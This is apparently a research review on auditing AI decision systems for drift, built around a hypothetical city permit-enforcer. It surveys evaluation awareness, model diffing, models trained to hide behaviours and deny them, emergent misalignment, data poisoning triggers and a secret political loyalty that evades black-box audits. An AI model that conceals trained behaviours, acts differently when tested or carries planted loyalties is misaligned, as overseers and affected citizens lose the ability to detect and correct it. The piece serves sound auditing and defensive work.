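With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the answers were harmful, but the same weights showed a steadily growing drift when reasoning was off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also showed a steady drift. When 75% of the answers were harmful, these measurements had moved 71% of the way to their values at 100%.

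In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, cutting the drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a row of meaningless dots also seemed to hide some of it, though Kaplan is less sure of that. He found little sign that the model was disguising bad intentions, because unacceptable reasoning led to an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning may let the model's earlier safety training influence the answer again. His experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and nobody knows whether the effect is as strong in larger models.

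Maintainers do change how much a model reasons, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. Suppose the permit office's maintainers train the enforcer on slanted examples in January and shorten its reasoning in June to save money. Refusals might not rise until June. Anyone reading the version history would then attribute the rise to the June change, which the maintainers could sincerely say they made to save money. The city would find the real source only by testing the January version with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan recommends testing every reasoning model with its reasoning on and off.

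### Imperfect judges

Many behavioral tests use a second AI model as a judge to score the answers, and the judge may be less capable than the model it scores. Kaplan argues that this matters less for detecting drift than for judging quality. A judge that is too lenient toward evasive answers is too lenient toward both versions, so the error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. In his experiments, the judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons he analyzed. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so asking more questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge.

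This is convincing as long as the judge stays the same and makes the same errors with both versions. But the judge is also a model that somebody maintains. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus rate the same written reviews, without the papers, and the newer version put 17 percentage points more of them above the acceptance line. An auditor who let the judge update could mistake drift in the judge for drift in the enforcer. A new enforcer might also give more persuasive reasons for the same refusals, so that the judge accepts refusals it had objected to before. Kaplan acknowledges that no judge can report a change it cannot detect. The permit office can avoid most of these problems by comparing the decisions directly, since a refusal needs no interpretation.

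### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is a harder problem, and a better judge would not solve it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) finds that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal activity that suggested a model had identified the exchange as a test in about 26% of problems in one programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

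It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, since the most blatant dangers may also look the most like tests. The study reports no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model guessed that refusing might be the "correct" answer but still carried out the dangerous instruction. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly in one study but had at most small effects on answers in another.

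Kaplan checked whether his questions resembled a test, and two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental drift, but he did not study a model that hides a change on purpose.

Test recognition matters most for drift when it differs between versions. If the launch version and the current version both behave a little better under test, the effect largely cancels out in the comparison, as a judge's bias does. If only the current version recognizes the test, it may match the launch version on every test case and still refuse more real marches. *The Evaluation Differential* mentions a possible example from OpenAI, where training against covert behavior reduced that behavior but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may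 have come from that awareness.

The city has an advantage over most testers because it doesn't need to invent questions. It can replay real past applications, though an old date or a street that no longer exists might reveal that they are tests. It could also send each new application to the launch version on the day it arrives and compare that version's answer with the current version's actual decision. The current version would be deciding a real case, so it would have no test to recognize, and neither version could have learned the outcome in training.

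## Can comparing two versions show what changed?

The city can send every new application to both the launch version and the current version of its enforcer and record where they disagree. Suppose the current version refuses forty marches that the launch version would have allowed. The city can tell from this count that the enforcer has become stricter, but not why. The threshold for refusal may have fallen, or the enforcer may have started treating applications with spelling mistakes as suspicious.

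A fixed set of test cases can identify the cause only if whoever wrote it suspected that cause. If no test route crosses a bridge, a new tendency to refuse marches on bridges can't affect the results. Model diffing looks for differences between two models without needing a list of suspected causes. It produces a description, such as "the current version refuses marches that would close a bridge", which the city can then test.

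In *Position*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can explain a change by examining the new version alone. They imagine a medical chatbot that recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies before an update and in 20% afterwards. Examining the new version might show that words such as "mild" influence it strongly, but only a comparison could show that "chest pain" used to influence it more. A refusal that rests mostly on the police note is a sign of drift only if the launch version relied less on such notes.

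Their formal definition suits sudden changes better than slow ones, because it counts a shift only when some measure changes by more than a set amount between consecutive versions.

### Comparing answers from the outside

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a way to compare two models that needs only black-box access. They take 1,000 requests that people have sent to chatbots and collect one answer per request from each model. Another language model reads each pair of answers and lists differences between them. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group in one sentence, such as "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The researchers discard any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

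These sentences are only guesses, so the researchers test them on 500 new requests. A judge model reads a sentence and two answers in random order, and decides which answer fits the sentence better or whether neither does. It doesn't know which model the sentence is supposed to describe. Two numbers summarize the result:

frequency = cases where the difference appears / all cases

accuracy = cases where it appears in the predicted model / cases where it appears

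Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this hides the important distinction between the two. The score is 0.1 both for a difference that appears in 10% of cases, always in the predicted model, and for one that appears in every case, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. The permit office would care much more about the rare, reliable difference. If the current version has become less favorable to marches on bridges, perhaps 4% of applications will show it, and that difference would get a lower combined score than some vague difference in tone.

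The procedure also needs a check for false findings. According to Kaplan, a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. A language model looking for patterns can easily invent a plausible explanation for such chance differences. Running the whole procedure with the same model on both sides tests for this, since it should then find nothing.

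Testing many guesses at once produces false alarms, just as repeated testing does. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, correct for this so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the reported differences should be false. They also use separate prompts for proposing differences and testing them.

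To test this, they secretly instructed one of two otherwise identical models to adopt a persona, and repeated the experiment with 36 personas. Their method identified the persona in every run, even though it used only prompts about other subjects. About 65% of those subjects revealed it. The method also reported no differences where the researchers expected none.

However, the number of findings is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. On one collection of prompts, Pope and colleagues confirmed about 108 of 135 proposed differences after a broad retraining and only 41 after an edit to particular facts. On another collection the order reversed, and they confirmed about 25 of 50 after the retraining and 37 of 50 after the edit. A city that received a list of thirty differences would have to read them to judge how much the model had changed.

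### Agents that choose their own questions

Two models may differ on only one subject, and a thousand ordinary requests may never touch it. To find such differences, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents" in 2026. These are language models that write their own questions. An agent starts from an ordinary request, such as one for a haiku about a rainy morning. In each of up to ten rounds, it can then send new prompts to both models and get up to five answers per prompt from each. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, try to disprove its own ideas, and report "no difference found" if the evidence is weak.

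The team ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models, and nearly every run ended with a finding. Another model picked out the most interesting ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to explain how to make a weapon, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a short stock sentence. Its successor sometimes complied, and when it refused, it explained why and suggested alternatives. Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, and it often called him Elias Thorne.

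The findings held up when the researchers spot-checked them. Some are trivial, but two concern how a model refuses requests, which would matter to a permit office. Probably no one would have written a test for stray helpline numbers.

When both models were the same, the agents rarely reported a difference. The team expects that these false findings would be even rarer if some agents proposed differences and others tested them.

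In another experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had given one copy of a model a hidden instruction that took effect only under a certain condition. The instruction might make the model reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British spelling when a prompt was under 30 words or mentioned an animal. Half of an agent's score was for naming the behavior and half was for naming the condition.

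The agents were generally better at naming the behavior than the condition that triggered it. They sometimes found both; one concluded that the model answered in French if the prompt was shorter than about 175 characters. Another model used British spelling when the prompt contained a spelling mistake, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one. One agent missed the British spelling and reported instead that the two copies answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. The team warns that the difference in how well agents named behaviors and conditions may reflect the particular ones it chose.

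There is still good reason to expect such a gap, because a single strange answer can reveal a behavior, but finding the condition that triggers it requires varying the prompt one feature at a time. The condition matters more to the permit office, since the city already knew from counting that the current version refuses more marches.

The team also tested whether the agent needed the original model. It made subtler changes, such as reversing a model's usual indentation in Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could compare the changed model with the original noticed the indentation but not the condition that triggered it. An agent that saw only the changed model reported that the model called almost every dog and cat Barnaby. That may well be true, but without the original, nobody could tell whether the habit was new. The agent with both models did better across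 nearly all combinations of behavior and condition.

### The trait that nobody found

Google DeepMind and Kempf and colleagues each examined a version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, that other researchers had trained to assume its user is female. Neither team's methods found this assumption, which is meant to affect the model's answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding.

Google DeepMind's agents found that the retrained model gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to say it was an AI before discussing a dangerous situation. The researchers checked several of these differences and thought they were real. They concluded that the test model was at fault, because its training had apparently damaged it slightly in several ways that were easier to see than the intended trait.

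Kempf and colleagues checked their data and found that the model had never expressed its assumption there. Few of the 1,000 requests gave it a reason to, and even when it has a reason, it expresses the assumption rarely and inconsistently. They conclude more generally that a black-box method can't find a difference that doesn't appear in the outputs.

Google DeepMind's defense is partly fair, since its agents found true differences. But it is less reassuring for an auditor, who can't ask for a better-behaved model. An update to the permit enforcer might also shorten its letters and change their layout, and fifty agents could all report those changes without mentioning bridges. Google DeepMind's agents were also free to write any question they liked, but without a hint about where to look, none of them wrote one that exposed the assumption.

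The city has such a hint, because it cares mainly about decisions on permits. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the behavior of interest. An agent that can send only permit applications and must ignore the wording of the letters would have far fewer distractions.

### Looking for the change inside the model

Kempf and colleagues tested a second way of comparing answers. A separate "reader" model processes both models' answers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the reader's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as "table syntax". The method then finds features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Its findings were about as accurate and about as interesting as those from having a language model describe the differences.

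The two methods described the same changes at different levels. Between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language model identified more use of tables, while the feature method picked up more of the pipe and hyphen characters that produce them. A city official would probably find the language model's description easier to use. Kempf and colleagues caution that neither method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself, and that their evaluation can't show how many real differences both methods missed.

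White-box diffing goes further and compares the internal workings of the two models themselves. One approach starts with their weights. Nobody can read billions of individual differences, but they may have a simple structure. The weights in each layer form large tables called matrices. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the change in a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

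*W*_new − *W*_old = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, the update pushes the layer's output toward *u* with strength σ when the input resembles *v*. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. For strengths of 10, 3 and 1, it is 110/100, or 1.1. A value this close to 1 means that the strongest pattern dominates the update.

The other approach compares activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a text. An auditor runs the same text through both models and subtracts one set from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this for the first five tokens of each of 10,000 random web passages and averaged the differences (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They then translated the average difference into words. They also amplified it while the retrained model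 was writing, to exaggerate whatever the training had added.

One of their models had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The web passages were not chosen for any connection to cats, yet the average difference between the two versions translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the difference was amplified and the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

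The researchers tried the method on 33 models and gave the results to an AI agent. The agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases, after asking the original and retrained models at most five questions. An agent without the internal measurements did so in 39% of cases, even with fifty questions. The first agent described the training correctly in detail in 30% of cases, and the second in 1%.

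A narrow fine-tune probably leaves such a clear trace because its examples all have something in common. If every example concerns baking, a constant push toward baking reduces the error on all of them, and the model learns to apply it everywhere. When Minder and colleagues removed the push, their models got worse at predicting the training examples. Two of the three models they tested this way also got better at predicting unrelated text, which suggests the push was a form of overfitting.

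Similar traces appear in the probabilities that models give to possible next words. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses small shifts in these probabilities to infer what a model was trained for, even from unrelated text. When researchers had trained a model on two subjects, the method could separate them. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examines weight differences in models that companies have released, and reports undocumented training priorities that include marketing strategies, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers confirmed several of their findings for OLMo, whose training data is public.

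### Results on AuditBench

These methods look most impressive on models that have not been trained to hide what they learned. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the model not to admit the behavior when questioned.

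For each behavior, some models trained on 40,000 invented documents that described it, and others trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. With 14 behaviors and two methods of training the models not to confess, this made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. This tool used a helper model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models.

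The investigator never saw the original model, so these results don't measure diffing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) adds the comparison with the original for the same 56 models. Its white-box method applies singular value decomposition to the weight differences and keeps only the strongest pattern in each matrix. The researchers hoped that this pattern would carry the hidden behavior and that the weaker ones would carry the training against confession. Discarding the weaker ones would then leave a model that still had the behavior but wasn't reluctant to discuss it.

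*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post about the same method, reports its success rates. After truncation, the researchers asked each model 15 general questions about unusual habits and had an AI investigator make ten guesses. The investigator succeeded for 85 to 98% of the document-trained models but only 18 to 38% of those trained on conversations, about the same as ordinary questioning. A second method from the paper, which exaggerates the differences between two models' next-word probabilities, did about as well. It can also work without the original model, by comparing the retrained model with one that has a safety prompt.

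The post suggests that the gap arises because a model that has read descriptions of its own behavior can repeat them, while one that has only practiced the behavior may be unable to describe it. Even before any training against confession, document-trained models admitted their behavior 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for conversation-trained models. The weight changes in the conversation-trained models were also less concentrated in one pattern, but according to the post, nobody has verified whether the strongest pattern produces the behavior.

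The permit enforcer resembles the harder group. It learns from past applications and the decisions on them, which show how to decide but don't describe the policy, so asking it to report a lower threshold might achieve little, even after truncation. It has also probably learned several things at once. When the researchers tried their method on a model trained to exploit 52 biases, the strongest pattern revealed none of the biases, and keeping three patterns revealed three.

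Black-box tools again compare well, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different investigators. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded with 83 to 87% of the document-trained models without access to the weights. Its overall rate of 58% implies an average of about 31% for the other models. A city without access to the weights would lose less than it might expect, but this harder group would not be easy to investigate with either kind of access.

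### Narrow updates and full retraining

The results above come mostly from narrow fine-tunes, which change one model slightly, for one purpose. There are several reasons to doubt that these results carry over to a full retraining or a switch to a new generation of models, either of which changes the data, the training methods and often the architecture at once.

Minder and colleagues found that broad training, of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. Fine-tuning for a general field left a partial one. Mixing unrelated text into a narrow dataset also weakened the trace, considerably so even at one part unrelated text to ten parts narrow examples. With equal parts, no agent's average grade exceeded the level for naming the general subject. The models had still learned much of what the narrow examples taught, although some had learned it less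 well.

Weights also can't be compared by subtraction if the two models have different architectures, because a weight in one has no counterpart in the other. Crosscoders, which learn a shared list of features from the activations of both models, avoid this problem in principle. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that published uses had mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version.

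*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can change how a model represents an existing feature, and that current methods can't distinguish this from learning a new one. Finding a feature for "blocked traffic" only in the current enforcer would therefore be a reason to run more tests, but it wouldn't prove that the launch version lacked the concept or that the current version uses it when refusing permits.

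Studies of successive releases usually measure behavior. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. This matters for an AI enforcer because a model's values could affect how it weighs free assembly against public order. But Kaplan points out that Naser did not state how small a change the measurements could detect, which makes it hard to tell a modest shift from noise. Many things also change together between releases, so a difference in scores, like those *The Moving Target* reports between generations of open models, can't show which change was responsible.

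### Comparing two permit enforcers

The city could start by giving a language model the files on the forty marches that the two versions disagree about, along with both versions' reasons. Suppose the model proposes that the current version is stricter about routes that cross bridges. The city could then take 200 other applications for marches that cross a bridge and make a copy of each, changing only the route so that it avoids the bridge. If the launch version refuses 20 of the originals and 18 of the copies, while the current version refuses 64 of the originals and 19 of the copies, the bridge accounts for nearly all of the new strictness. The city would then know which applications the current version treats more strictly, as well as how its decisions changed. It should repeat the test with reasoning switched off, in case reasoning is hiding part of the shift.

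If the city could also compare the weights or activations, the result would depend on how the maintainers made the update. Suppose they added sixty refusals of marches that block traffic to the original 2,000 examples and retrained the enforcer on everything. The trace would probably show that the model had learned about permits, police and routes, which the city already knew. If they had instead trained the previous version on only the sixty refusals, "traffic" and "bridge" might stand out. The city could therefore ask the maintainers to train on each batch of examples as a separate update, with a snapshot before and after it. Ciaperoni and colleagues also recommend using intermediate versions to find out when a change began.

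A switch to a new underlying model needs another approach. The maintainers might replace the model and revise the training examples in the same month, and then attribute any extra refusals to the new model. To check this, the city could have them train the new model on the old examples as well. The results might look like this:

| Underlying model | Training examples | Borderline marches refused |
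|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 50% |
| New | Old | 57% |
| New | Revised | 66% |

Here the new model would account for 7 points of the increase and the revised examples for 9. The division isn't exact, because the same examples can affect two models differently. Training the old model on the revised examples would show how much this difference matters. If its refusal rate rose from 50% to about 59%, the city could be fairly confident that the revised examples had made the enforcer stricter with either model.

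## How small a change to training data can shift a model unnoticed?

Adding sixty refusals of peaceful marches to the permit enforcer's training examples would probably make it stricter about blocked traffic. It could also change how the enforcer treats applications that have nothing to do with traffic, because training on one kind of case adjusts weights that the model also uses for others.

A simple approximation shows how far the effect of one example can reach. Let *f*(*x*) be the enforcer's tendency to refuse application *x*. Let *g*(*x*) be a list with one number per weight, giving how fast *f*(*x*) rises as that weight rises. A small training step that makes the enforcer more likely to refuse application *z* changes its tendency to refuse *x* by roughly

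η × *g*(*x*) · *g*(*z*)

Here η is the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the same weights push both applications toward refusal, the total is large and positive, and learning to refuse one makes the model more likely to refuse the other, even if the two have no words in common. Anyone with the weights can compute this for two given applications, but not for applications that nobody has written yet.

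OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in models in public use. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced this to a training reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. During training, however, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Some answers that mentioned goblins also ended up in the training examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

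OpenAI learned of the change from people, not from a failing test. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in the investigation. OpenAI found the cause only several months later, after a second, larger increase in the word's use. "Goblin" is also a rare word that anyone can count, so this change was easier to detect than a slight deference to the police would be.

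### Broad harm from narrow examples

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws that it did not mention. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

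Emergent misalignment was stronger in more capable models. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 but low for weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Other teams have found the effect in open models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, usually at higher rates in larger models, although Google's Gemma models did not follow this pattern. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0 to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

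Training on the same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in each example had explicitly asked for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson. Neither did training on secure code or training a model to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content. An assistant that hides flaws in a user's program seems malicious, but one that supplies them on request does not. Later studies support this idea. One found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code.

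*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm also varied widely between questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would bring out the most. If the same were true of permits, an auditor could use the launch version's internal activity to guess which applications an update was most likely to affect, though nobody seems to have tried this.

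A standard safety test could easily miss emergent misalignment, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The models also gave more misaligned answers when asked to format their replies like code, as in their training. A city that tested its enforcer with chat questions might therefore see less change than it would in real application files.

The permit office has some protection because most of its training examples would still be sound. In one study cited by Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. Kaplan trained models on varying proportions of harmful medical advice and measured milder changes at 25%, but sixty refusals would be less than 3% of the permit office's examples. Further training on a modest number of good examples also reduced the misalignment considerably.

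### When a few hundred documents are enough

A small share of planted data is much less reassuring when the planted behavior appears only in response to a rare trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The planted documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. Planting 100 documents did not work, but planting 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

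Before these experiments, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to corrupt. The largest models read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. In fine-tuning, the number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

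But 250 documents are not always enough. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviors and did not test whether these would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also found that more training on clean text weakened the effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more complex behavior after full later training. They found that 250 documents had no effect in any run, 2,500 produced the behavior on 1.4% of prompts in one model with 4 billion weights, and larger shares often had much stronger effects. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity also depends on how far its training has progressed.

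Using more planted examples can even have less effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion weights picked up a planted habit from 500 examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. When the same model trained on 100,000 planted examples alone, it showed the habit at most 4% of the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that diluting suspicious data makes it safer.

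A few hundred documents can plant one behavior while another requires three quarters of the dataset, likely because the two face different amounts of competition from the other training data. No clean document shows what to do after a made-up phrase, so a few planted ones can determine how the model responds to it. A general disposition, such as being honest with users, competes with every example that shows the opposite behavior.

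The sixty refusals make up 60% of the permit enforcer's examples about blocked traffic, which probably matters more than their small share of the whole dataset. The enforcer's treatment of rare kinds of assembly would be even easier to shift. If the original 2,000 examples included only three torchlight processions, adding ten refusals for such processions could largely determine how the enforcer treated the next one.

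### The hidden loyalty that auditors missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a planted behavior more complicated than producing gibberish. They gave models a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in ways that would help this politician, even toward violence. Otherwise, the models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants.

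The researchers did this with versions of Qwen-2.5 that had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 test conversations designed to trigger it. When the conversation concerned the right politician but lacked the triggering circumstances, the rate was at most 2.5%. When the user's plans would have helped a different politician, it was at most 1%. In ordinary chats, the models' probabilities for the next word barely differed from the original's. (The 70% may be slightly too high. An AI judge did the counting, and in a check of 50 conversations it made five mistakes, all of them false alarms.)

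In the fixed audits, the researchers used prepared prompts to try five ways of drawing out the secret, including asking about it directly and writing the start of a confession for the model to finish. They also used an automated auditor, an AI system that holds its own conversations with the model, and varied how much information they gave it in advance.

| What the auditor knew | Fixed audits: replies that revealed the loyalty | Automated auditor |
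|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The circumstances that trigger this loyalty | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The politician it favors | 0–17%, depending on model and method | Scores close to those of the original models |
| Both the politician and the circumstances | 18% in a test of the middle-sized model | Loyalty appeared in 40–50% of conversations |

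Each 0% for a single method and model is based on only 30 replies, so the true rate could be almost 10%. But none of the 1,350 replies from the three models in the first three rows revealed the loyalty. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, only about 5% of replies revealed it. The highest rate, 17%, came from asking the middle-sized model directly.

Knowing the circumstances without the name did not help at all, and knowing everything created a risk of false positives. In the automated audits, the original models also sometimes gave answers that looked loyal, and the smallest did so in 70% of its conversations. An auditor without the original for comparison might have wrongly concluded that a model had been altered.

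Lamerton and Roger got clearer results by repeating an audit with other politicians' names. In the fixed audits of the middle-sized model, 18% of replies showed loyalty to the politician the model actually favoured, compared with 4 to 8% for four others. This method works well for confirming a suspicion, but forming one this way takes many more conversations. With fifty possible politicians, twenty circumstances and twenty conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 20,000 conversations.

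These results may understate or overstate how hard hidden loyalties are to find. The largest model was small by the standards of late 2026, and the loyalty was fragile, since even an automated auditor with full information could elicit it only about half the time. A more skilled attacker might plant a more reliable loyalty. But the auditors used only black-box methods, and the researchers expect white-box methods to do better.

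Loyalty to a party would also be easier to detect in a permit enforcer than in a chatbot, because it would have to appear in decisions that the city keeps on file, whereas a chatbot's loyalty might appear only in private conversations. Suppose someone trained the permit enforcer to favor the mayor's party in close decisions about marches. The city has a short list of local parties, so it could take real applications, change only the organizer's affiliation, and see whether the decision changed. The test could still fail if the favoritism depended on some further detail, such as an approaching election, that was missing from the old files.

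### Reading the training data instead

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with different amounts of ordinary chat and trained a new model on each mixture. They then drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data.

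| Planted share of the data | Model showed the loyalty when triggered | Best fixed audit when the auditor knew the politician | Conversations rated 5 that were planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

The loyalty survived dilution, and the fixed audits found almost none of it. The screening model wasn't told what to look for, but it still gave its highest rating, 5, to some planted conversations at every level of dilution. Its precision fell as the planted share did, although the last column has so few conversations that one more or less would change the result a lot. The model also missed some planted conversations. A random sample of 100 would contain about twelve, six and three of them respectively, so it probably gave a 5 to half or fewer.

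That may be enough, because one obviously bad example is a reason to read the rest. If a screening model flagged three examples in every hundred, an official at the permit office would have about sixty of the 2,060 to read.

Screening worked here partly because the planted conversations showed an assistant encouraging political violence, which would shock any reader. The sixty march refusals would look like reasonable decisions by a cautious official, and a model asked whether they were "concerning" would probably pass them all.

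Before each update, the city could run the launch version on the new training examples and list those where its decision differs from the one in the example. If the launch version would have granted permits to all sixty marches, all sixty would be on the list. The list would also include any corrections of real mistakes, so somebody would still have to read it and judge each case. The city should also compare the reasons given in the examples, since Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with the same decisions but different reasoning can produce very different models.

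Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some data can shift a model's preferences even after the data is filtered and rewritten. They recommend supplementing data screening with white-box methods and audits of the finished model. *AI Integrity* (2026), which treats tampering as a national security problem, recommends running black-box and white-box tests at every saved stage of training and combining them with audits of the training data.

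### Ordinary choices with side effects

The evidence about triggered gibberish and secret loyalties matters to the permit office if someone might corrupt the enforcer on purpose. In that case, the security of the training process matters too. Most maintainers, however, would choose examples they believed were right. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) provides the best evidence about them.

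The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers that a company might use. One set had 200 economics questions with answers that favored free markets, and another gave left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic language, and did not mention parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's automatic moderation.

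The researchers then asked the models about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. An AI judge scored each answer's politics from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left. Averaged across subjects, the right-leaning training moved answers by −0.186 and the left-leaning training by +0.168. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved.

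Datasets with more practical aims had similar effects. Training on 62 business and finance questions shifted the model about three quarters as far as the academic sets did. Fifty examples of workplace advice, which emphasized systemic causes and the affected employee's perspective, moved the model left by 0.152. All the political models scored within a percentage point of the original on a standard mathematics test, so a check of general ability would not have revealed the shifts.

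A model that helps decide protest permits could be trained on fifty well-written answers that all begin with the concerns of residents and shopkeepers and treat the organizer's plans as a risk to manage. Each answer might be sensible, and a reviewer could approve every one, but together they might make the model more wary of public protest in general.

A maintainer who aims for neutral examples can still change how a model answers questions on other subjects. The researchers also wrote a set of balanced economics answers, and the model trained on it ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. They suggest that balanced material can still have right-leaning implications relative to the original model. Another possibility is that the original leaned left, as many language models do, and the training moved it closer to the center.

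The evidence has several weaknesses. The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion weights, where the two economics sets moved answers by −0.04 and +0.09. GPT-4.1's score on an independent opinion survey moved in the expected directions, but only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Graham and colleagues tested only models that don't reason before they answer. Kaplan's results suggest that reasoning might hide some of the shift, but don't show that reasoning would remove it.

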